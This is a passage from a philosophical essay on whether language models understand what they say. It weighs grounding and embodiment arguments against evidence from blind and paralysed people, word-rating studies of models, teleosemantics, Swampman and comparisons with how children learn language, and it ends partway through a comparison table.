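If the constitutive claim, that understanding requires a body, is true, no test result could show that a language model understands. The gap claim, that lacking a body may leave gaps in a model's understanding, only helps decide what to test. Anyone who makes either claim has to apply it to people too, including people blind from birth and people who can hardly move.

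### Harnad's dictionary and the octopus

Suppose you know no Chinese and try to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. You look up a word, then the words in its definition, and only ever find more symbols. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Grounding is the connection between words, or a system's internal states, and the things they are about. Harnad argued that this connection has to start with the senses.

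He didn't require this for every word. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and then pick out a zebra. In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad holds that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, which comes from perceiving and acting. He suggests that some of their apparent depth comes from constraints in human language that have an effect at very large scale.

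The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020. They defined meaning as a relation

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

where *E* is the set of expressions in a language and *I* is the set of things people intend to communicate. Each pair in *M* matches an expression with an intent, which is usually about something outside language, such as getting someone to open a window. Training text contains the expressions without the intents, so Bender and Koller argued that a model trained only on text can't learn the relation between them.

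In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is very good at finding patterns but has never seen the islands or anything on them. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but then the islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help.

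The octopus example supports the gap claim less well than it did in 2020. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a message like the islander's and got useless replies, but a current model can give sensible advice about bears. The octopus had read only the messages between two islanders, while the model has read about bear attacks and making tools. Someone could still make the constitutive claim that good advice wouldn't show that the adviser knew what a bear was, but the octopus's failure to help doesn't support that claim.

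*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a review of this debate, describes a more precise version of the argument by William Merrill and colleagues. The assertions in a text can give a learner enough information to imitate knowing what a language's expressions mean, provided each expression always has the same value. If the value can change with the context, as it does for "here", the task can become impossible for any computer program. The result concerns what can happen in some languages, so it doesn't tell us how much English a model can learn. The same limit would apply to a person who had only the text.

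### Meaning and reference without a body

The cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that meaning comes largely from how concepts relate to one another, which text can reveal. Colours show both the strength and the weakness of this idea. If red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple are spaced evenly round a circle in that order, red is one step from orange and three from green. If we then move every name three places round, "red" labels green and "orange" labels blue, but the distances between the names stay the same. Someone who knew only those distances couldn't tell which colour was red.

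More relations help to locate red on the circle. Red is also the colour of blood, and red light has the longest wavelength we can see. Only one place on the circle fits all of this. A vast collection of text contains such a detailed pattern of relations that perhaps only one way of matching words to things would fit it. This answers the objection that "blood" and "wavelength" are just more words, as in the Chinese dictionary, because a dictionary gives little information about each word. Xie and Alanwar cite a related argument by Anders Søgaard that reference is probably, though not certainly, learnable from raw text.

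Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a model's internal states can refer to things in the world even if the model has no body. The people who wrote the training text were in contact with those things, so the states can carry information about them. The argument also requires that training gave the states the function of carrying that information, so it depends partly on the model's causal history.

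In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that models bypass the grounding problem without solving it, by using content that people have already grounded. In their formal scheme, people can consult what others have written, but they also have a direct connection to the world, called experience, which models lack.

Having a body is a real difference between the student and the model, but it is a smaller difference for some subjects than for others. The student has never been in orbit either, and learned about space stations from astronauts, physicists and teachers. On this subject, both the student and the model rely on content that other people grounded. The student's own experience of weight may add something, and the examiner can ask questions to find out what.

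### Grounding without a body

Most of these arguments concern contact with the world, which is not the same as having a body. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define embodiment as presence in physical space, and grounding as giving symbols consistent values that depend on something outside the symbols. They take intelligence to consist of motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience, and argue that all of these except prediction require grounding, but none requires a body.

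Their example is a program that has to earn a certain amount of money on the internet by a deadline. It can write software, offer it for sale and change its plans based on what people buy. A person helps with tasks such as identity checks but contributes no ideas. Although the program never touches anything, its success depends on the world outside its text.

The conclusion depends heavily on their definition of intelligence, and someone who thinks understanding requires a body could reject that definition. But the distinction is useful. When a model writes a program, runs it and reads the error message, it is in direct contact with the thing it is supposed to understand. A student learning to program has the same kind of contact and needs hands only to type.

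David Chalmers goes further, arguing that there could be a "pure thinker" that had never sensed anything but could still think, for instance about mathematics. No human case can confirm this, because everyone we know to have understood anything has had at least one sense. Even Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, learned language through touch. These cases fit the learning claim but don't prove it. All these people also had neurons and parents, and that doesn't show that understanding requires either.

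### Living things with something at stake

The psychologist Mariel Goddu and the philosophers Alva Noë and Evan Thompson give another reason for treating people and models differently. They hold that only living agents, for whom something is at stake, can know things. On their view, a language model is a tool that such agents use, and it doesn't know physics, just as a street map doesn't know the way to the station.

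This view must mean that nothing can matter to a system that doesn't have to keep itself alive, and that knowing anything requires that something matter. Blind or paralysed people can't be counterexamples, since they are alive. The view also can't require people to care about the subject, because a bored student can understand free fall. But the student's need for food doesn't explain why their answer about the tower is right. The comparison with a map is also weak, because a map doesn't show what would happen if someone closed the road.

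Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a difficult, long-term goal in a complicated environment, and that a sufficiently difficult digital goal could serve the same purpose. They add that although every intelligent agent so far has been an organism, this doesn't show that an intelligent agent must be one. Defenders of the living-agent view can answer that a goal set by a programmer isn't the program's own. An exam can't settle this point, which is the main disagreement, because the living-agent view doesn't imply that the model will get any particular question wrong. Until someone gives a better argument for that view, the model shouldn't lose marks because of it.

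### People who can hardly move

Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, had a stroke in 1995 that left him able to move little more than his left eyelid. He dictated a memoir by blinking. So understanding doesn't require being able to act on the world in ordinary physical ways, although Bauby could draw on decades of bodily experience.

People whose movement has been limited from early in life are a better test of the learning claim. Some children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles, never walk. Arpad von Gontard and colleagues reported in 2002 that children and adolescents with the disease had normal intelligence. In 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested people born with no arms or with very short ones. Results varied somewhat from person to person across eight experiments, but the participants could generally recognise, predict and remember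 arm and hand movements they had never been able to make as well as anyone else could.

Other evidence suggests that the brain does use its capacity for movement to process language. Reading about actions activates the motor cortex, and damage there can make action words harder to process. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* says that such activity might be necessary for knowledge of actions, useful without being necessary, or neither. The effects of brain damage suggest that it is useful, but the evidence from people born without arms suggests that it isn't necessary, at least for understanding what they see others do.

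All these people still have bodies, so someone could insist that understanding requires at least a minimal body, but they would have to say what the body contributes. If they answer that even people who can't move feel weight and pressure, they are requiring sensation, and they would have to account for people who lack a sense.

### What people born blind know about colour

The philosopher John Locke thought a blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow but would mistake "yellow" for a texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested this kind of knowledge in 20 people blind from birth. Blind and sighted participants sorted cards naming 30 animals into groups by shape, skin texture or colour. The researchers then measured how closely the groupings matched, from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

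| Sorted by | Blind group and sighted group | Average sighted person and sighted group | Average blind person and sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

The difference between individual blind and sighted people was small enough to be chance for shape, but large for colour. Sighted people grouped polar bears, sheep and swans together because they are white, while blind participants made no groups like this. When people ranked animals by size, the two groups' average rankings were nearly identical, but individual blind people agreed with a separate sighted group only 50% of the time, compared with 81% for sighted people.

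Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. For example, blind participants judged that bats have the skin texture of mammals and the shape of birds. If they were mainly remembering what sighted people had told them, they should have known most about colour, which sighted people found by far the easiest to describe. Instead, they knew least about it. Learning about appearance through language can therefore involve a good deal more than repeating descriptions.

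Later work by some of the same researchers found more agreement between blind and sighted people about how colour works. People born blind understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why, according to the National Eye Institute (2021). They also make inferences about the colours of unfamiliar objects much as sighted people do, the science writer Emma Barratt reports. Many know that red is closer to orange than to green, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age share the sighted intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly.

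Blind people may also know an object's colour without using it to classify the object. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort these foods. We don't conclude from this that they fail to understand what a banana is.

People born blind understand a good deal about colour, though they miss some particular facts and colour comes to mind less readily for them. If understanding red includes knowing what red looks like, they lack that part, and so does a model that has never seen anything. This requirement is fair because it gives the same result for both, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that any understanding of colour requires sight.

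People who have never seen can understand colour, so understanding it doesn't require sight, but this doesn't show that text alone would be enough. They still have touch, hearing and the experience of moving around, and they learn from far less language than a model does.

### Comparing models' ratings of words with people's

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, made the corresponding comparison for models. Thousands of people had already rated words for things like how exciting they are, how much we experience what they name by smell, and how much we experience it by moving our legs. The researchers had four models from 2023 rate about 4,400 of these words, then tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other.

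The table shows on how many scales they found no good evidence that it did.

| Model | Trained on images | Other scales, such as emotion (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |

As the gap claim predicts, the models did best on scales unrelated to the senses or the body, and worst on movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people describe movement less often in text, or that learning about it depends more on having a body. If the first explanation is right, the gap comes from the text, and a person who had only the text would have it too.

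The test wasn't quite the same for people and models. The researchers asked people how much they themselves experienced something. The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked them how much "human beings" experienced it. A closer comparison would ask people born blind how much sighted people experience each thing by sight.

GPT-4's results also don't fit a simple rule that each kind of knowledge requires its own sense. According to *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, GPT-4's ratings for taste agreed with individual people's about as well as people's agreed with one another, even though GPT-4 had trained on images but had never tasted anything.

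In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) reduced the gap without adding any senses. They compared which words GPT-4o-mini and people treated as similar across all the sensory and movement ratings. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after they trained the model further on human ratings of other words. A version trained only on Dutch sensory ratings also improved on English words, including on movement, which its training ratings hadn't covered.

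This may mean that the model already had much of the information and learned to express it on the scale. But training on people's ratings also provides information from people with bodies. When the researchers trained a version on questions and answers instead, its ratings improved much less. The study shows that a low score doesn't prove the gap is permanent, and that a high score may not carry over to other tasks.

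### Newer models and what comes to mind

Newer models show a similar contrast between rating and other tasks. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the models rated nouns on 14 scales, such as emotion, colour and touch, the best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings. The correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.89.

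In another task, the models listed four things they associated with each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social life, and associations with other words. They then checked whether people and models used each category for the same nouns. No model's average correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. The models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned feelings less. Bigger models weren't reliably better, and a second experiment with different words and categories had similar results.

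The figure for people compares the averages of two groups. One person repeating the task ten times, as each model did, would probably match the group less well, but the study doesn't report how much less. Even so, the gap is large, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

What comes to mind first is different from what someone understands. The blind participants who knew that bananas are yellow but didn't sort by colour showed a similar gap between what they knew and what they used. To test whether a model understands what "justice" means, the examiner should ask it whether a particular trial was just. Whether the model mentions anger before courts matters more if the examiner is testing its understanding of how an injustice feels to the victim, or if the model will be used to comfort people.

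In *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick recommends looking for measurable differences between models and people instead of ruling out understanding in models because they lack grounding. If nobody can find any differences, there is little reason to claim that grounding matters for the question. Researchers have found some differences in word ratings and lists.

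### Adding images and robot arms

Most leading models now train on images as well as text, so Harnad's objection to text-only systems doesn't apply to them in its original form. He required only some symbols to connect directly to the senses, and images might provide that connection.

Xu and colleagues found some evidence that training on images brings a model's ratings closer to people's. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on scales related to sight. How closely a scale was related to sight explained 70% of the variation in improvement between these two models, but only 26% between two Google models. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed, so images may not be the cause. GPT-4o-mini accepts images too, but before Wu and colleagues trained it further, its ratings of how much people experience things by sight had almost no correlation with people's ratings (−0.08).

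In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu's study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) add that we don't know how much sensory experience language already contains, or whether every sense adds much. They suggest testing models trained on sounds or smells to find out.

A model can also have a camera and not use its images. Xie and Alanwar gave models images and text that disagreed, and many of the answers copied the text. They also tested systems that control robots. One system followed the instruction in 97% of trials when only the instruction showed which task to do. In other scenes, the layout of the objects had always been enough to identify the task during training. When the researchers changed the instruction in those scenes, the system never followed it. A second system followed the changed instruction in 28% of trials and completed neither task in 42%.

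These robots had arms and cameras, but in the second kind of scene their actions didn't depend on the words. People also act out of habit, for instance when they say on a Saturday that they are going to the beach and then drive towards work. As with the surgeon riddle, the examiner should check whether a reminder corrects the mistake.

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, propose three checks on whether a system connects words to things: whether it interprets single words correctly, whether it can handle new combinations of them, and whether it fails when the mechanism that is supposed to make the connection is switched off. In a simple simulated world, their agent interpreted each word accurately but failed on a combination the auditors had held back. An examiner could use the first two checks on a person, for example by asking someone who has only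 ever fetched red plates and blue mugs to fetch a red mug.

### Which subjects need a body

Of the three claims about bodies, the gap claim holds up best when we apply it to people. Blind people have gaps in what they know about colour, and models have gaps on questions about the senses and movement. The learning claim fails as a general rule about any one sense or the ability to move. A weaker version, that understanding physical things requires some contact with them, fits every human case but leaves open how much of that contact can come through other people. The constitutive claim is plausible only for some targets.

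| Target | Evidence from people | How to treat a model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics or programming | No particular sense seems to be necessary | Lack of a body doesn't count against it |
| How colour works, or why things fall | People can learn a great deal about what they have never seen or felt | Mark its answers, and ask about likely gaps |
| Which animals are the same colour | People born blind often don't know | Expect mistakes unless it has learned this from text or images |
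| What red looks like | People born blind don't know | If it has never seen red, it lacks this part too |
| Being able to ride a bicycle | Someone who can't move may understand how it balances but can't ride it | Give credit for the explanation, and for riding only if it controls a machine that can ride |

Free fall belongs in the second row. The examiner could look for a gap by asking whether a bowling ball would be harder to shake than a tennis ball inside the floating station. It would, because the bowling ball has more mass, even though neither ball presses on the hand when it is still. The student knows what a bowling ball feels like on Earth, but that could suggest the wrong answer, since people lifting one notice mostly its weight. If the model answers correctly and explains why, it should get the marks.

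## Deciding whether learning history counts against understanding

The student dropped things throughout childhood and then learned about free fall in a few years of lessons. The model learned about it by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. An examiner who counts this history against the model could mean either of two things.

A candidate's learning history may be evidence about whether it understands. A right answer is weaker evidence of understanding if the candidate had already read it, and the examiner can reduce this problem by asking new questions. Alternatively, the right history may be part of what understanding is. A candidate without that history would then understand nothing, however well it answered new questions.

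We can find out which of these a person means by adapting Gilestro's concession test. We ask whether they would credit a model with understanding if it had the same learning history but passed every test anyone can devise and turned out to use general rules internally. If they would, they were treating the history only as evidence.

### The argument from next-token training

Developers trained the model to predict the next token in text that includes thousands of physics explanations. Many people think this fully explains its good answers, and conclude that we have no reason to add that it understands them. Grzankowski and colleagues call this a debunking argument and say it needs two premises: that the explanation from training competes with the explanation from understanding, so accepting one means rejecting the other, and that the explanation from training is better.

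Training and understanding are probably not competing explanations of a model's correct answers, because training might be how the model came to understand. Predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic problem. Training on varied text gives a model a huge number of such problems, and it might learn to reason because reasoning helps to solve them.

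They also doubt that the explanation from training is better, because although it is simpler, it would fit any output, right or wrong. If we say that a model can work out what people believe, we predict that it will pass other tests of that ability, which we would not predict from saying only that it was trained to predict text.

This last claim goes too far. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Tom McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained on prediction should do better when the right answer is probable text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability. They tested GPT-4 on messages in a simple cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet. It decoded 51% correctly when the message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. A later study found that OpenAI's o1 did much better overall but still showed the effect. An examiner can therefore use facts about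 training to decide where to look for mistakes. Those facts don't show that the model reached its right answers without understanding, since people also make out garbled speech more easily when it forms a likely sentence.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the argument is stronger for reports of conscious experience. Training text contains many descriptions of pain, and a model could produce another without feeling pain. A model can't get the answer to a new physics problem from text in the same way, because nobody has written it down.

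In another version of the argument, a model's learning history rules out understanding altogether. Emily Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a model's text can't express an intention to communicate, because its training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent what people intend, especially when developers train it on human preferences. They add that nobody knows enough about minds to say with confidence which kind of learning history understanding requires. Anyone who stipulates one without argument begs the question against those who think models understand.

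The charge is fair against someone who merely stipulates that learning history matters, but not against someone who has an independent theory of why it does. Such theories exist, and they were developed for people and animals.

### Selected only to reproduce

The parallel with evolution that Herrmann and Levinstein drew for belief also counts against the claim that training makes understanding unnecessary. Evolution did not select our ancestors for explaining why astronauts float, so by the same reasoning we would have no need to say that the student understands anything. Nobody accepts this conclusion, because understanding things helped people to survive. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) similarly compares natural selection, which assembles genes into working organisms, with training, which assembles associations between tokens into organised answers.

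The student learned physics from lessons, which directly reward answers that the teacher accepts. A debunker can object that lessons aim at understanding. But as with prediction and reproduction, understanding is one way to earn the reward, and there may be easier ways.

The better objection is that the model had more opportunity than our ancestors to succeed by easier means than understanding. Our ancestors couldn't survive by continuing text that earlier survivors had written, whereas a model can often predict a physics text by recalling a similar one. This difference is real, and it concerns the evidence for understanding. It gives the examiner a reason to set new questions, but not to ignore the answers.

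### What a state is supposed to detect

The main theory that treats history as part of what makes something a representation starts from the fact that thoughts can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke can't be mistaken. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that many philosophers appeal to history to explain how error is possible. For example, natural selection favoured some cells in the visual part of the brain because they responded to edges, which gave them the function of detecting edges. A cell that fires when there is no edge fails at that function and so misrepresents what is there.

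Ruth Millikan developed this idea, known as teleosemantics, mainly in terms of evolution. Fred Dretske gave learning a larger role. On his account, as Goldstein and Levinstein summarise it, a state represents whatever it carried information about when the subject finished learning to use it. This offers an answer to Fodor's puzzle about a brain state that is triggered by dogs but also by horses seen in bad light. If the state reliably indicated dogs by then, it means "dog", and a subject in whom a horse triggers it has mistaken the horse for a dog.

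Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, give an example of how this might matter for a machine. A bank's neural network gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a score of 550, and she asks what makes that number a measure of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the calculations, which don't help. It also tells her that the programmers trained the network to match credit scores human assessors gave in millions of old cases. With other training data, the same initial program could have ended up rating people's politics.

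If a second network trained on politics had, by chance, ended up with exactly the same weights, the number 550 would seem to mean something different in each network, although nobody could find a difference by testing or inspecting them. Training history plausibly determines what the number is about, but it is less clear that it also determines whether a network understands.

### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson described a case that challenges such theories. Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into a perfect physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and goes home to write philosophy. Davidson himself thought Swampman couldn't recognise the friends, because he had never met them, and couldn't mean anything by his words, because he had never learned them.

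Suppose lightning creates Swampman as a copy of a good physics student an hour before the exam. Swampman gives excellent answers, including to questions the student had never seen. He has the right abilities and internal organisation, but neither evolution nor learning selected any of his states for any function. On a strict selection theory, his thoughts aren't about anything, so he can't understand free fall.

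The philosopher Nicholas Shea takes a more moderate view. According to Landau and Keren, he accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they can acquire it once Swampman interacts with the world and learns from the results. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, lists the three processes that can give states content on Shea's account: natural selection can favour a behaviour, the behaviour can help its owner survive, or feedback can reinforce it. Swampman's food-related states could therefore acquire content soon after he starts eating.

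His thoughts about orbits would probably take longer, since he rarely gets feedback on them. An odd consequence is that Swampman might give the same answer about the tower on Monday and Friday, using the same unchanged part of his brain, but perhaps be talking about gravity only on Friday, because someone told him on Wednesday that the answer was right.

Defenders of selection theories can accept this. A perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money, even if no test of the note could reveal the forgery. But being money is a matter of status, whereas an examiner wants to know what the candidate can do, and selection theories don't predict that Swampman will get any question wrong. Wu (2026) also disputes how much these theories explain, arguing in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that they explain what a state represents in a creature already organised to use it, but not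 how any creature first came to be organised that way.

### Whether training is selection

A language model is in a stronger position than Swampman because it has a history of adjustment. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can give the model's states functions because it is a kind of selection. It keeps changes to the weights that reduce the model's errors, much as natural selection keeps traits that help an organism reproduce. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while training calculates which way to move each weight, because both processes create a goal and a distinction between succeeding and failing at it.

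Other work supports them on this point. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) compares training to selective breeding, where a breeder also steers the variation. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) proves that if a program randomly changes a network's weights and keeps changes according to their effect on its errors, the network follows the ordinary training procedure with some noise added. This does not require a population of competing networks.

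The strongest reply is to grant all this and ask what the training selected for. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it and people keep writing "Warsaw". A model that outputs "Warsaw" would then be wrong about Poland but right about the next word, so pre-training would keep rewarding that answer. As in the earlier objection that beliefs have to aim at truth, pre-training seems to target how people write rather than how the world is.

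Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, supports this reply with a different case, a model trained on an elaborate invented language whose words refer to nothing. The model would presumably learn to predict this language as well as it would a real one.

Williams answers that later training can reward truth, which is similar to the answer Hofweber and colleagues gave about belief. Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal stage should make the difference, since models were already impressive without it. That was reasonable for the models of 2024, but much of current models' ability in mathematics and programming comes from later training on problems with checkable answers.

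Goldstein and Levinstein answer that tracking the world can be a means to predicting text, and this applies to pre-training too. Selection for a result can give a state the function of doing something that helps achieve it. A frog's ancestors reproduced partly by catching flies, so its internal states can have the function of detecting flies. Similarly, if a model predicts geography texts by keeping track of real capitals, the states it uses to do this might have the function of tracking capitals.

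Williams agrees that this is possible and suggests how to check. "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", so the pattern of real capitals differs from the pattern of words. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit each pattern more closely and see which change improves its predictions more. He describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers pushed a model's representation of a city away from its true location, and the model got worse at naming the country. But they didn't test the pattern of words, and they scored whether answers were true, although pre-training had rewarded only probable ones.

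The Warsaw case also applies to students. A teacher with an out-of-date answer key will keep rewarding "Warsaw". We don't conclude that the students have learned only about the key, because they also hear about Poland from other people, who sometimes correct them. If those other sources and corrections make the difference, a model can have them too, by looking things up and learning when it is corrected.

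### Names that pass from speaker to speaker

The student has never met Isaac Newton, but can still talk about him. Saul Kripke explained this by a chain in which somebody named the baby and the name passed from speaker to speaker until it reached the student. On this account, the student can refer to Newton even if the student knows very little about him and most of what the student believes is false.

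For Kripke, a speaker joins the chain by learning a name from others and intending to refer to the same person they do. He needed the second condition for cases like a dog that someone names Castro. The owner took the name from the Cuban leader but doesn't intend to talk about him. A model got the name from people's writing, so it may meet the first condition, but if it has no intentions, it fails the second and isn't part of the chain.

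To avoid this requirement, Grindrod adapts an account from Gareth Evans, who distinguished producers of a naming practice from its consumers. Producers can meet or recognise the named thing and add information about it. Consumers rely on what producers have passed on, as everyone alive does when they talk about Aristotle. Grindrod argues that models are consumers, and that a consumer uses a name in the fullest sense. His version differs from that of Evans, who required an intention to take part in the practice.

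He reaches a similar result from Millikan's theory of language. Speakers keep repeating a word because it does something useful for them and their hearers, and a new use of the word has its usual meaning if that usefulness helps to explain why it appeared. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand produces nothing meaningful, because the usefulness of the words doesn't help to explain the tracing. It does help to explain a model's output, because the model learned from the history of the words' use.

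Unlike people, language models learn about nearly everything they discuss second-hand, but it isn't obvious that this matters for any particular subject. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do. A model trained to predict these recordings would know far more about how things look and move than a text model does, even though it would still learn everything second-hand.

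Dependence on producers has practical effects. Chen and colleagues mention model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models get irreversibly worse as they drift from the original data. Human gossip can degrade in the same way when nobody checks it.

Grindrod's conclusion is about whether a model's words are meaningful, which falls well short of understanding. Someone who has overheard the word "quark" can ask what a quark is, and the question is about quarks. If models belong to the chain, "gravity" in a model's answer refers to gravity. That removes one objection, but the examiner still has to find out what the model knows about gravity.

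### How much language a child hears

Recordings from American homes suggest that a child hears between two and seven million words a year. At five million a year, an 18-year-old student would have heard 90 million. Doubling this to allow generously for reading gives 180 million.

Most leading companies don't disclose how much text they train their models on, but Alibaba said that its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, were trained on about 36 trillion tokens. That is very roughly 27 trillion words, or 150,000 times the student's total.

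Children learn from more than words, so the comparison may exaggerate how much more slowly the model learns. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has estimated that by the age of four, a child's eyes have sent about 10¹⁴ bytes to the brain, roughly as much data as a leading model's training text contains. Much of the visual data is repetitive, so the two figures are hard to compare. The child's brain is also the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, whereas a model starts from random weights. A human genome holds less than a gigabyte, which is too little to include the contents of a physics course, but it can specify a brain that is good at learning physics. Unlike the student, the model has also learned medicine, law and dozens of languages from its text.

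The amount of text a model has been trained on is therefore no reason to deny that it understands. Someone who needed ten years to grasp free fall understands it as well as someone who needed a week, if they can now do the same things with it. But the amount does affect the evidence. The more a candidate has read, the more likely it is that a given question is familiar. A learner with little data also has to generalise early, while one with a vast amount can answer many questions using narrow rules that each cover a few cases. We should therefore expect a model to do worst on rare combinations of familiar things, such as a space station on a tower.

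### Models trained on as much text as a child

Researchers can test how much the quantity of text matters by training models on less. In 2021 Yian Zhang and colleagues compared models trained on between one million and 30 billion words. The models needed only about 10 to 100 million words to learn most of the grammatical and semantic features tested, but far more to acquire common-sense knowledge.

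The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a smaller category. The best entries in the first year outscored some models trained on trillions of words on the contest's language tests. This is good evidence that a network can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears. But the comparison with children is only approximate, because the text included books and encyclopedia articles, and some entrants ran their models through it hundreds of times.

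In 2024 the organisers added a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world. Their baseline models, trained on 100 million words, scored about 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. A child who has heard that many words knows a great deal about the world, and presumably learned much of it by looking, touching and asking. Models may need so much text partly because it has to replace these other ways of learning.

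Adding images has so far helped less than one might expect. No entry in the 2024 contest's category for text and images beat the organisers' baselines. In a smaller experiment published the same year, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of six months and two years, along with the words that people said to him. They then tested whether the model could match a word such as "ball" to one of four pictures, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The model was right 62% of the time with pictures from the same videos, but only about 35% of the time with pictures of objects from elsewhere. It had learned some words from a small part of one child's experience, but it generalised much less well than a child would.

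### The order in which abilities appear

Infants a few months old look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another. They have expectations about objects long before they can talk, and they learn the word "gravity" years after that. A text model has no such stage before language, and is trained on nursery rhymes and orbital mechanics in the same run.

Even so, children and language models learn language in a partly similar order. Linnea Evanson and colleagues (2023) compared 48 small models with 54 children aged from 18 months to six years. The models learned grammatical skills in a consistent order that partly matched the children's. The differences are larger for individual words. Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen (2022) found that a word's frequency matters much more for models than for children, and that whether it names something concrete affects the two quite differently.

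If understanding free fall requires an earlier, wordless grasp of falling, the model should make mistakes that no child would make, for example about things too obvious for anyone to write down. Those mistakes are worth testing for. But early experience can also mislead. In the early 1980s, Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked college students where a ball would land if someone dropped it while walking. Despite a lifetime of dropping things, about half thought it would fall straight down, but it keeps moving forward with the walker as it falls. The same false belief could lead a student to misjudge the floating astronauts, who also keep moving forward with the station.

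### Acting and being corrected

Children learn by acting as well as by watching. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein reported an experiment with pairs of kittens in a carousel, in which one kitten's walking carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards the kittens that had walked could judge depth normally, but the passive ones couldn't until they had moved freely for about two days. Contact with people can also matter. Patricia Kuhl and colleagues found in 2003 that American nine-month-olds learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds by playing with a speaker, but not from recordings of the same speaker.

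Pre-training is passive, like riding in the basket, so a model may mistake correlation for causation. A barometer falls before a storm, for example, and someone who had only watched might conclude that holding the needle still would prevent the storm. Trying it would show that it doesn't. But text contains many reports by people who ran experiments, and a learner can pick up their methods. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained artificial agents only to imitate an expert who carried out experiments. When the agents could then experiment for themselves, they used the results to discover causal links that had never appeared in their training.

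Correction doesn't neatly separate children from models either. In 1970 Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon found that parents tended to object when a small child said something false but let bad grammar pass. When a girl said of her mother "He a girl", the mother agreed. Later research found that parents often repeat an ungrammatical sentence in its correct form, so children do get some help with grammar. Pre-training does nearly the opposite of what the parents in the 1970 study did, because it corrects the model at every token for departing from the text, whether or not the text is true. Later training on problems with checkable answers is closer to what those parents did, and a model that runs the programs it writes learns from its mistakes in the ordinary sense.

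### Three human cases

Any requirement about learning history must apply to people as well as language models. Suppose one student memorised model answers the night before the exam. Suppose an adult learned orbital physics entirely from books and did the exercises, but had no teacher or laboratory. Suppose, finally, that Swampman is a copy of the good physics student.

| | Crammed student | Adult with books | Swampman | Language model |
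|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had not seen the answers | No | Mostly | Yes | Often unknown |
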